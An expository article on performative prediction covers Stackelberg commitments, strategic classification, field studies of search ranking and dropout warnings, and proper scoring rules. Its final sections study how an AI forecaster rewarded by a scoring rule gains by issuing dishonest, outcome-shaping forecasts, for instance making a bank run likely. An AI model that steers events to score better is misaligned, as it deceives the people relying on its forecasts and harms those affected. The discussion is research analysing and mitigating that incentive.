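In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, publicly commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, then plays a best response (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*). In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that earns her the most once the follower has responded.

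Suppose the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell. (Lecture slides from the University of Illinois use the same game with 1 less for the leader in every cell.)

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should choose Up, which earns her 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he chooses Left, and the leader earns 2. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium.

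If the leader commits to Down, the follower will choose Right and she will earn 3. She can do better still by committing to a fair coin toss between Up and Down. The follower then expects 1/2 from either choice, and if he chooses Right, the leader earns 3.5 on average.

If the follower chose Left instead, the leader would earn only 1.5. She can remove this risk by playing Up 49% of the time, which makes Right slightly better for him and earns her 3.49. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir that in most games the leader can get as close as she likes to what she would earn if the follower broke ties in her favour.

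According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), the leader must be unable to go back on her commitment, and the follower must see it before he moves. In this game, the leader would gain by switching to Up once the follower has chosen Right, and a follower who expected her to switch would choose Left.

The leader's payoffs have the same structure as in Newcomb's problem. Playing Up adds a fixed amount, like taking both boxes, and the follower playing Right adds a larger amount, like a full second box.

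### The developer's two positions

A developer who deploys a model acts as the leader, and the population's response is the distribution D(θ). The optimal model is her best commitment because it has the lowest loss after people have responded. The stable model is a best response to the data that the population produces in response to that same model. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore match optimal models with Stackelberg equilibria and stable models with Nash equilibria.

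The two-by-two game fits the function V from the earlier comparison with ratifiability. Let p be the chance of Up that the follower responds to, and p′ the chance with which the leader actually plays it. If the follower breaks ties in her favour, then

V(p; p′) = 3 + p′ if p is at most 1/2, and 1 + p′ if p is higher.

For any p, the best response is p′ = 1, so always playing Up is the only stable policy, and it earns 2. The optimal policy is p = 1/2, which earns 3.5. A leader who deployed the optimal policy and then retrained on the results would switch to always playing Up, and her earnings would fall to 2 once the follower adjusted.

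The comparison holds even if people do not adapt on purpose, as when a high interest rate makes a loan harder to repay.

### Strategic classification

In strategic classification, people do adapt on purpose. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the example of loan applicants who sign up for many credit cards to raise their credit scores. The usual model assumes that an applicant with original features x knows the bank's model f and reports the features x′ that maximise

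f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change.

Suppose there is one applicant at each true credit score from 0 to 99, and those with a true score of at least 50 will repay. The bank announces a cutoff and accepts everyone whose reported score reaches it. An applicant will raise her reported score by up to 20 points if that gets her accepted, but by no more than she needs. Raising it does not make her more likely to repay.

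If the cutoff is 50, everyone with a true score of at least 30 gets a loan, including 20 people who will not repay. If the cutoff is 70, only people with a true score of at least 50 can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes. A cutoff of 70 is therefore the bank's best commitment.

A bank that starts at 50 and retrains will not reach the best cutoff. In its records, 20 of the 21 applicants who scored exactly 50 failed to repay. A cutoff of 51 would have rejected all 21 with only one mistake, so the bank moves to 51. The applicants adapt, and the bank keeps raising the cutoff for the same reason until it reaches 60. At that point 11 of the 21 applicants at the cutoff repay, so a higher cutoff no longer looks better. The bank stops there and makes 10 mistakes in every round. Every cutoff from 60 to 70 is stable, and 60 is the worst of them.

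The stable cutoffs depend on every applicant adapting. Suppose one in ten people at each score never does. With a cutoff of 60, the records will then include some people with scores from 50 to 59 who would have repaid, and a cutoff of 50 would have let them in without admitting anyone worse. The same problem arises at every cutoff above 50, while a cutoff of 50 or below attracts people who will not repay. No cutoff is stable, though 70 is still optimal, with an average of two mistakes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report more generally that, under the usual model of perfectly rational applicants, stable models can cease to exist once some people do not act strategically.

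They also point out that this model predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that real populations often do not show. Real applicants would not all report exactly the cutoff, because some would misjudge it and others would overshoot.

Applicants may also adapt by becoming better borrowers, for example by paying off debts. If raising a score in this example actually made people repay, a cutoff of 50 would produce no mistakes and let in 20 more people than a cutoff of 70.

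### Who leads

The bank led in this example because applicants had time to adapt to each cutoff before it changed. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the leader is the side that updates less often.

If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it, so the filter's owner leads. But if the owner retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. The present filter hardly matters to them, because their success depends on the filter that the owner will train in response to their new emails. They should therefore choose emails that result in a filter they can get past.

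Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-sharing drivers who sometimes log off together. The platform's algorithm responds to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and the drivers then log back on.

In the two-by-two game, the leader would earn 2 instead of 3.5 if she became the faster side. The follower would then commit first, and he would choose Left because she would answer either move with Up. But both sides can do better when the applicants lead, as Zrnic and colleagues prove for a linear regression in which applicants can shift their features by a limited amount.

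Suppose each applicant has a true feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals that feature. Applicants want high forecasts and can add up to 2 to the feature they report. The bank forecasts θ times the reported feature, and its loss is half the squared error. If everyone adds m, then

bank's loss = (1 − θ)²/2 + m²θ²/2, and applicants' gain = mθ.

If the bank leads, applicants add the full 2 for any positive θ, and the bank's loss is lowest at θ = 0.2. If the applicants lead, they know that the bank will respond to m with its best fit, θ = 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is then m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1.

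| | Amount added | Bank's θ | Bank's loss | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The performative optimum here has a loss of 0.40, the lowest any fixed model can achieve against applicants who respond to it. The bank gets a lower loss if, instead of fixing its model, it retrains quickly and applicants know this. It has then in effect committed to a rule of giving the feature less weight the more people exaggerate it, which gives applicants a reason to exaggerate less.

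The result treats the applicants as a single player. An applicant acting alone would have almost no effect on the bank's next model, so she would do best to add the full 2 while everyone else added 1. If every applicant added 2, the bank's loss would return to 0.40. Applicants therefore need some way to coordinate, as the drivers had.

Zrnic and colleagues find the same preference in logistic regression when only applicants with negative outcomes can change their features. In that setting, neither side ever does worse when the applicants lead. In simulations, both sides did clearly better with the applicants leading if at most half the applicants had positive outcomes and the rest could change their features a lot. If 90% had positive outcomes, or if the possible changes were smaller, the order of play made no difference in the long run.

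They also assume that applicants update at a fixed speed that the bank can observe. If applicants could choose their speed and both sides preferred to lead, each might keep waiting for the other to move.

The side that updates more slowly can lead, but to do so it must also anticipate how the other side will respond. A bank that updates slowly but only refits its model to the latest data does not use its position as the potential leader.

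| Slower side | What it responds to or anticipates | Where the process can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The latest data | Stable model |
| Bank | How applicants will respond to its next model | Optimal model |
| Applicants | The present model | Stable model |
| Applicants | How the bank will retrain | Applicants' best commitment |

### Finding the best commitment

To lead well, the bank has to estimate the performative risk of models it has not deployed. The easiest case is a convex risk, because a search that keeps moving downhill will then reach the minimum. A convex loss does not guarantee a convex risk, because the data change along with the model.

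Miller and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of the contraction theorem, the performative risk is convex if ρ is at most 1/2 and a condition they call mixture dominance also holds. This condition concerns any two deployed models and the model halfway between them. Every model's loss on data from the halfway model must be no higher than its loss on an equal mixture of data from the other two. The same must hold for other weighted averages. The curvature of the performative risk is then at least γ − 2εβ. For the biased coin, this bound is 2 − 4ε, which equals the actual curvature.

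The convexity limit of 1/2 is half the threshold below which retraining converges. In the earlier example where retraining led to the worst model, ρ was 0.8, low enough for convergence but too high for convexity.

The performative risk can be convex even when the effects are strong enough to make retraining diverge. In a location family, deploying θ shifts every case by the same amount, proportional to θ. If the outcome averages 3θ when the forecast is θ, and the loss is half the squared error, retraining triples the forecast each round and so diverges from any start except 0. But the performative risk is 2θ² plus a constant, which is convex and has its minimum at 0.

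When the risk is convex, the bank can deploy slightly altered versions of its model, compare their losses and move in the better direction. This requires no knowledge of how people respond, but it needs on the order of d²/Δ² samples for d parameters and a permitted excess risk of Δ. With ten parameters and an excess of 0.01, that is about a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

#### Estimating the response first

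Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for location families.

1. Deploy many randomly chosen models, and use the results to estimate how far the data move for each unit change in the model.
2. Deploy the model with all parameters at zero, and collect data that the model has not shifted.
3. Use the estimate to predict the data that any other model would produce, and choose the model with the lowest predicted performative risk.

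For sufficiently smooth and strongly convex losses, this needs on the order of d/Δ samples if the data have about as many dimensions as the model. In the example above, that is about a thousand samples instead of a million. In the credit simulator, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the search that only compared losses had not fully converged after a million.

The same idea works for the biased coin. A forecaster could deploy θ = 0 and then θ = 0.5, and find that when X is 1, heads comes up 70% of the time under the first and 80% under the second. If she knows that the probability is linear in θ, she can work out that μ and ε are both 0.2 and that the optimal model is θ = 1/3, which she has never deployed.

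The saving depends on knowing the form of the response. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) shows that strategic applicants form a location family if their score is a weighted sum of their features and their costs are quadratic. Applicants who respond to a cutoff do not, because some change their features and others don't. The first stage also requires the bank to use randomly chosen models on real applicants, a drawback that the sample count doesn't measure.

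#### Following the full slope

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which corrects gradient descent for the model's effect on the data. The gradient of the performative risk has two parts, the change in loss on the present data and the change in loss caused by the data shifting in response to the model. Ordinary retraining by small steps uses only the first part, while performative gradient descent estimates both.

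To estimate the second part, they assume that the data distribution has a known form with some unknown parameters, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean. After each deployment, the bank estimates the mean and compares it with its earlier estimates to learn how the mean changes with the model.

One of their examples has a loss of θz, with θ between −1 and 1. If the mean of z is 0.5 + θ, the performative risk is θ² + 0.5θ, so the optimal model is θ = −0.25. The only stable model is θ = −0.5, but full retraining doesn't converge to it and instead jumps between −1 and 1.

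Performative gradient descent starts with an ordinary gradient step, which takes θ from 0 to −0.125 at a step size of 0.25. The mean of z falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so the bank learns that the mean changes one for one with θ. It can then use the full slope, 0.5 + 2θ, which takes θ to −0.1875, then −0.219, and on towards −0.25.

The method needs at least as many earlier deployments as the model has parameters, which would be impractical for a large neural network. It also uses only the slope at the current model, so if the performative risk has several local minima, it may converge to one that isn't the lowest. The basic version assumes that people adapt immediately. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends it to populations that adapt slowly.

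#### Ruling models out

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume neither convexity nor a known form for the data. When the bank deploys a model, it observes a sample of data as well as a loss, and their method uses that sample to score every other model. These scores are nearly right if people respond only weakly to the model.

The performative risk of an untried model θ′ differs from its loss on data from a deployed model θ by at most Lε times the distance between the two models. For the coin with μ and ε both 0.2, Lε is 0.4. Suppose the forecaster has deployed only the stable model, 0.25. On the resulting data, a model at distance r from 0.25 has a loss r² higher than the stable model's, and deploying it could lower that loss by at most 0.4r. If r is more than 0.4, its performative risk must be higher than the stable model's. This single deployment rules out every model above 0.65.

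The method keeps deploying models from the remaining set and discarding those that cannot be optimal. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure its cost by performative regret, the total amount by which the deployed models' performative risks exceed the lowest possible one. After T deployments this is at most of the order of

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is a measure of how many models are close to optimal, and it is at most the number of parameters. If people do not respond to the model at all, only √T remains, which comes from sampling error.

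The bank must know L and an upper limit on ε before it starts. The guarantee also weakens quickly as d grows. When the second term dominates and d is 10, halving the average regret takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. For location families, Jagadeesan and colleagues give another method whose regret grows only as √T, so halving the average regret takes four times as many deployments.

A rough model of the response may therefore be more useful than none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Lin and Zrnic on the excess risk of methods that use an incorrect model. One part of this risk comes from the model's error and remains however much data is collected, while the other shrinks quickly with more data. If the first part is small and data are scarce, such a method can do better than one that assumes nothing about the response.

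### Learning, steering and the case for each standard

Suppose the bank is using a model φ and considers replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the new model's performative risk as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

*Learning* lowers the first term, which is the new model's loss on the current data. *Steering* lowers the term in brackets, which is the change in loss from moving the data.

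In the credit-score example, suppose the bank has settled on a cutoff of 60 and considers 70. On its present records, a cutoff of 70 would have turned away 20 people who repaid, so it looks twice as bad as the current one. But when the bank announces the new cutoff, those people will raise their scores and the 20 mistakes will disappear, so the first term is 20 and the second is −20. A bank that only learns from its present records will never try 70, even though it is the better cutoff.

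The main argument for optimality is that a bank that cares about its losses after people have responded should compare its options by those losses. The bank can also include effects on applicants in this comparison, whereas a penalty that depends only on the data has no effect on retraining.

If the bank does not include those effects, however, a lower loss may come at the applicants' expense. To get in, people who will repay have to raise their scores by a total of 55 points when the cutoff is 60 and 210 points when it is 70. Researchers call the cost to qualified people of getting accepted the *social burden*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if a bank assumes perfectly rational applicants, its optimal rule imposes a higher social burden than under a broad class of other assumptions about behaviour. Steering can also lower the loss by making people more predictable, as when the optimal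 forecast for the coin exaggerated the chance of heads.

A bank that aims for stability does not need to predict how people will respond to its model. It can check the model against data it already has, and once the model is stable, it has no reason to retrain. Stability is therefore also the safer aim when the bank is likely to misjudge the response.

Suppose the bank believes that applicants can raise their scores by 20 points, but they can raise them by only 10. It commits to a cutoff of 70 and turns away 10 people who would have repaid. If it had started with a cutoff of 50 and retrained, it would have stopped at 55 with only 5 mistakes. The best commitment was a cutoff of 60, with no mistakes, but the bank could find it only by learning how much applicants could raise their scores.

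The bank can steer people only to the extent that its model affects what they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this ability performative power, and compare a firm without it to a seller who must accept the market price. Such a firm can learn but not steer, so committing to a model gives it no advantage over retraining.

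## How strong the effects are in deployed systems

The convergence theorems depend on how strongly and how smoothly people respond to a model. Most experiments in the field, like the credit-scoring simulation, assume a response and then test a training method against it. Studies of online search and school dropout warnings have instead measured the response in deployed systems.

### Online search

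A firm's performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that it could cause by altering its algorithm. Let a₀ be what the algorithm does now, A the set of alternatives, and z(a, q) the outcome for a person or search q under action a. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed this definition in 2022:

PP = the largest value, over all a in A, of the average over q of E|z(a₀, q) − z(a, q)|.

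If people always clicked on the result they wanted, wherever it appeared, a search engine would have no power over clicks.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated a lower limit on this power for Google. They had in mind an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged results pages before the user saw them. For each Google search, it randomly chose the original page or one of six altered versions. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, about 99% of them on Google.

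| Change to the page | Result that moves down | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap first and second | First | 44% |
| Swap first and third | First | 63% |
| Swap second and third | Second | 39% |
| Swap first and second, and add ads and shopping boxes | First | 66% |

The last row covers only searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the total.

In the first row, the result's share of all clicks fell from 43% to 24%. If the clicks were independent and split evenly among the seven versions of the page, the margin of error on that change would be about 1.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because all the clicks came from just 85 people, whom the researchers had recruited personally or by email. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain when a result moved down two places.

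Swapping the first and third results lowered the first one's click rate by 27 percentage points. Performative power is the largest effect over all the alternatives, so Google's power over clicks on the first result is at least 0.27. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also consider a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. If rearranging the page reduced the clicks from those two positions by 53%, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

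Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. All the tested rankings were therefore close to performatively stable, and an engine that ranked results by clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. The contraction theorem allows only one stable model when ρ is below 1. Rankings have no smooth parameters from which to calculate ρ, but a weak response would be unlikely to produce several stable rankings. The rankings were not equally good, because Google's original first result drew more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there. An engine that had only used one order could not learn this from its own records.

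Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that changing one results page would not affect how people used the next. They kept the changes small to make this plausible. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. That suggests larger changes could have lasting effects.

The random trial has the same limitation as the car manufacturer's trial described at the start. Participants could not tell when the extension had changed the order, so they presumably trusted the top result as much as they usually trust Google's. If Google always put worse results first, people might learn to look further down or use another engine. The experiment measured how people respond to a single page, which may differ from how they would respond to a ranking policy.

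### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. The system labeled students "high risk" if their predicted chance was below about 75.5%, "moderate" if it was between that and about 81.5%, and "low" if it was higher. The department advised schools to help high-risk students first. If this help worked, the warnings would be self-defeating.

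Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for this effect with a regression discontinuity design. Students just above and just below a cutoff have nearly the same score but different labels, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff measures the effect of the label. The full dataset covered about 215,000 students, but the comparison used only those within 0.01 of a cutoff, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

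| Change of label | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 0.38 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 0.17 | 1,888 |

Neither estimate is statistically significant. The high-risk label may have helped considerably, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a slight harm. With the same estimate and about twice as many students, the confidence interval would have excluded zero. A second test was also inconclusive about whether adding the system's scores to the other information about students improved predictions of who graduated.

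Schools may have done little with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of a warning system in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but there was no effect on suspensions or low grades.

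Later theory papers treat the Wisconsin result as firmer than it is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites it as showing a discontinuous jump at the cutoff in the chance of graduating. Farina and Perdomo cite it, along with the search experiment, when they call the assumption of a weak and smooth response "patently false in practice". The search experiment supports their claim that the response is not weak. The Wisconsin estimate has the sign they need, but it does not establish a jump.

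Even a real jump might not disrupt retraining much. Suppose 74% of a group of students would graduate with a moderate-risk label, and the high-risk label raises that rate by five points. A forecast of 74% gives them the high-risk label, so 79% graduate. The next model forecasts 79%, which gives them the moderate-risk label, and the rate falls back to 74%. As in the threshold example, this group has no stable forecast. But each forecast is off by only five points, which adds 0.0025 to a squared loss that would be at least 0.166 even if every forecast matched the true rate.

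Statewide, the response would be even smoother, because a small change in the model moves few students across the cutoff. Lowering every score by 0.01 would give the high-risk label to roughly 940 more of the students in the comparison. If the label raised each student's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, about 45 more of them would graduate, or 0.02% of the full dataset. At the top of the confidence interval, about 110 more would. A jump in how schools treat one student therefore need not produce a jump in the distribution map. It does produce one when many students have the same score, as they would if a model gave everyone the same forecast.

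The scores were also badly calibrated. About 80% of White students with scores near 0.35 graduated, as did about 80% of non-White students with scores near 0.6. Effective warnings would push graduation rates above the predicted ones, but a label that raises them by five percentage points cannot explain gaps of 45 and 20 points unless its effect was far larger for students well below the cutoff.

The department retrained its models every year, but on old data. It trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, the latest five groups with known outcomes. A label's effect therefore took about five years to reach the training data, where it was mixed with records from before the first scores. Theoretical work usually assumes instead that each new model is trained only on people who have responded to the previous one.

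### Detecting an effect

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses hospital models to illustrate how a forecast can make itself less or more likely to come true. A forecast that a patient will return soon after discharge can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. These examples explain how a forecast could change an outcome but do not measure how often it does.

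A hospital may not be able to detect the problem from its own records. If doctors withdrew treatment from every patient the model predicted would die, its forecasts would look accurate even if many of those patients could have recovered. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) uses a more direct test, changing some forecasts at random and comparing the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl find that this often works, but that some effects can't be detected with the number of altered forecasts available. For example, a simple trial would need about 1,100 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 75% to 80%. Detecting a rise to 76% with the same chance would take about 29,000 per group.

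This test is designed for outcome performativity, where a forecast changes the outcome but not the person's features. Kehrenberg and colleagues count the school warnings as an example, but say that car navigation does not fit straightforwardly. Giving different forecasts to randomly chosen drivers would not show a navigation app's full effect on traffic, because each driver's delay depends on where the app sends everyone else.

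Performative effects are harder to detect when data arrive continuously and also change for other reasons. Standard drift detectors can detect that the data have changed, but not whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that separates changes caused by the model from other changes by making predictions on a fixed schedule.

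1. Divide the range of one feature into bands, and predict "yes" in every other band and "no" in the rest, whatever the deployed model would predict.
2. After a set number of cases, swap the two predictions.
3. In each period, measure whether correctly predicted cases became more or less common, and do the same for incorrectly predicted ones.
4. Test whether the two sets of changes differ over many periods.

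A recession would rarely follow the same schedule as the swaps, so a difference points to the predictions as the cause.

In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the method usually found the stronger effects. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no effect, although the significance level was 1%. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset in which anyone had detected performative drift, so they added an invented feedback loop to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for loan applications and water quality, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed for credit card fraud, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent.

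Such drift may still be common. Once a deployed model reaches a stable state, the data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect even if the model strongly affects people. The method also requires deliberate mistakes, so a bank using it would have to reject some applicants it expected to repay and lend to some it expected to default.

### Language models and their own text

A language model affects its successors when its text ends up in their training data. Farina and Perdomo include language modelling among the fields with such feedback loops, and a distribution map can describe a simple one. Suppose a share λ of the next model's training text comes from the current model, and the rest comes from people whose writing has not changed. With the usual loss, the best-fitting model produces each word as often as it appears in the training text.

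Suppose people use a word 1% of the time, the present model uses it 3% of the time and λ is 1/2. The next three models will use it 2%, 1.5% and 1.25% of the time. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model's usage and human usage by λ, so retraining converges to human usage as long as λ is below 1. If λ is 1, every model is stable because it fits its own text perfectly, whether or not it writes like a person.

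Training on a limited sample can also make rare words disappear. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of a model's output, and the next model learns its word frequencies from a random sample of 1,000 words of that output. There is a 37% chance that the word is missing from the sample. If it is missing and λ is 1, no later model will use it. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety model collapse.

Like the credit simulation, these calculations assume how the data respond to the model, and real training is more complicated. Old text stays online, so the data depend on many earlier models, and modelling them requires a transition map with memory. People may also pick up habits from the models they use. If human usage moved 40% of the way towards the model's in the example above, each round would multiply the error by 0.7 instead of 0.5.

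A similar loop can arise in routing, even if no model trains on another's text. A routing program chooses which language model should answer each question, and it can learn from the results of its own choices. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) tests its statistical methods on a routing system of this kind, among other cases, and concludes that estimates from such data need to account for the system's influence.

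## Scoring rules and honest forecasts

A scoring rule gives a forecast a number that depends on what then happens, and higher numbers are better. The usual loss for training a language model, with its sign reversed, is a scoring rule that one could also use to pay a human forecaster. A developer usually takes the loss as given and looks for a good model, whereas someone who buys forecasts must choose a rule under which the forecaster does best by reporting what he believes.

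### Why proper rules reward honesty

Let p be the forecast probability of an event. Two common rules are:

| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln p | ln(1 − p) |
| Quadratic | 1 − 2(1 − p)² | 1 − 2p² |

If the forecaster believes that the probability is q, his expected score S(p, q) is the average of the two scores, weighted by q and 1 − q. A rule is *strictly proper* if, for every q, reporting p = q has a higher expected score than any other forecast. For the quadratic rule,

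S(p, q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q. For the logarithmic rule, the slope of the expected score is (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), so the expected score rises until p reaches q and falls afterwards.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p), a strictly convex curve that is lowest at p = 1/2. If a forecaster reports p when the event has probability q, his expected score is a straight line in q that touches the curve at q = p. The line is below the curve everywhere else, so a false report always has a lower expected score than an honest one. Gneiting and Raftery proved that every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G whose tangent lines give the expected scores in this way.

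Convexity also means that honest forecasters expect higher scores on more predictable events. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.50 for an honest forecast of 50%. This is harmless unless the forecaster can affect the event, in which case he has a reason to make it more predictable.

### When the forecast changes the probability

Suppose that announcing a forecast p sets the true probability to f(p). A fixed-point forecast satisfies f(p) = p, so the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed-point forecasts as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on them when making decisions. The argument from 1954 shows that such a forecast exists if f is continuous.

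Take f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The only honest forecast is 0.70, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.580. For any forecast p, the expected score is

−0.12 + 1.84p − 1.2p²,

which is highest at p = 0.767. The true probability is then 0.713, and the score is 0.585. The event has become more predictable, which is worth 0.011 to the forecaster, while the exaggeration costs him 0.006. (The optimal model for the biased coin exaggerated for the same reason.) Under the logarithmic rule the best forecast is 0.752, when the true probability is 0.710.

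For smooth rules and a smooth f, any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left-hand side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′ measures how strongly the forecast moves the probability, G′ how much an honest forecaster gains from a higher probability, and G″ how heavily the rule penalises small errors.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem in every case. For any such rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, some function f has p* as its only fixed point but gives another forecast a higher expected score. The proof starts with the case where the true probability always equals the forecast. Because G is convex, some forecast more extreme than p* then scores higher than p*. The proof next moves the true probability slightly towards p*, which makes p* the only fixed point. If the change is small enough,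 the more extreme forecast still scores higher.

For example, let f(p) = 0.9p + 0.07, whose only fixed point is 0.70. The honest forecast again has a quadratic score of 0.58. A forecast of 1 makes the event 97% likely and scores 0.94.

Honest forecasts are almost never optimal, because the error in the formula is zero only if f or G is flat at the fixed point, which would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, there is zero probability that an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point.

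### How large the errors are

When forecasts have little influence on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is close to the true probability. Let ε be the sensitivity, here the steepest slope of f. For a yes-or-no event, this forecast differs from the true probability by at most ε/2 under the quadratic rule and about 0.22ε under the logarithmic rule. In the first example, where ε = 0.2, these limits are 10 and 4.5 percentage points, and the actual errors are 5.3 and 4.1. If ε is below 1, the forecast differs from the fixed point by at most the same limits divided by 1 − ε.

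Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They drew 1,000 random linear functions f and found the best forecast for 948 of them; the rest took too long to solve. The distance between the forecast and true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. A forecast that puts one probability seven percentage points too high and another seven too low is off by about 0.10.

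Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from a uniform distribution. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with this distance (0.41) than with the forecast's influence (0.31). The simulation is better evidence that such errors are common in principle than of their size in practice, because nobody knows how closely real responses resemble random linear functions.

### Rules that reduce the error

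By the error formula, a rule keeps the error small if G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G′(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every p, so the error is at most ε/K. With ε = 0.2 and K = 20, it is at most one percentage point. In the first example, the best forecast is then 0.7125 and the true probability is 0.7025. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to prove that a buyer who knows ε can make the error as small as she likes for any yes-or-no event.

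The drawback is that the penalty for an error varies greatly with the true probability. With K = 20, overstating a true probability of 75% lowers the forecaster's expected score by about 22,000 times as much as overstating one of 25% by the same amount. A human expert would hardly care about accuracy at the lower probabilities, and a model trained on this rule might learn them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with such small errors has this defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

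With three or more outcomes, there is a level of error for any given sensitivity that no proper rule can guarantee to avoid, even with uneven stakes. This is because forecasts with the same honest score form curves, and f can be such that moving along one of these curves pushes the true probabilities towards higher-scoring values. But the unavoidable error may be small. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the proof rules out only guarantees tighter than about 0.0025. The best achievable guarantee could be much weaker, but the theorem does not show that it is.

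### Choosing among honest forecasts

When f has several fixed points, honesty does not determine the forecast. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and depositors react so that the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Their expected scores under the quadratic rule are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. The 60% forecast cannot have the highest expected score of the three under any strictly proper rule, because G, the expected score of an honest forecast as a function of the probability forecast, is strictly convex.

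A dishonest forecast gets the highest expected score. If the system announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected score is 0.89. A system that maximised its expected score would therefore make a run very likely, although a forecast of 10% would have been honest and much better for the bank.

A steep exponential rule would bring the forecast close to 90%, which is nearly honest but still bad for the bank. Reversing the rule, so that G falls as p rises, would bring it close to 10%. The buyer can therefore choose between the highest and lowest fixed points, but only if she knows in advance which outcome she prefers. The forecaster still has an incentive to influence events, even if that incentive now favours the outcome she wants.

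### Removing the reward for predictability

One remedy is to train a system to match outcomes as if its forecasts did not affect them. Such training can settle only on a stable forecast, which is also a fixed point. In the first example, a forecaster who starts at 0.767 and refits repeatedly moves to 0.713, then 0.703, then 0.701. No-regret learning can produce accurate forecasts in a similar way.

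This removes the incentive to prefer one fixed point to another, but the starting forecast still determines which one is reached. In the bank-run example, refitting from a forecast of 55% leads to 10%, while refitting from 65% leads to 90%.

The incentive to influence outcomes can also return when a developer tries several training methods and keeps the one with the highest total score, because this selection favours methods that produce influential forecasts. Hudson (2025) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, even if nobody trained it to take its influence into account.

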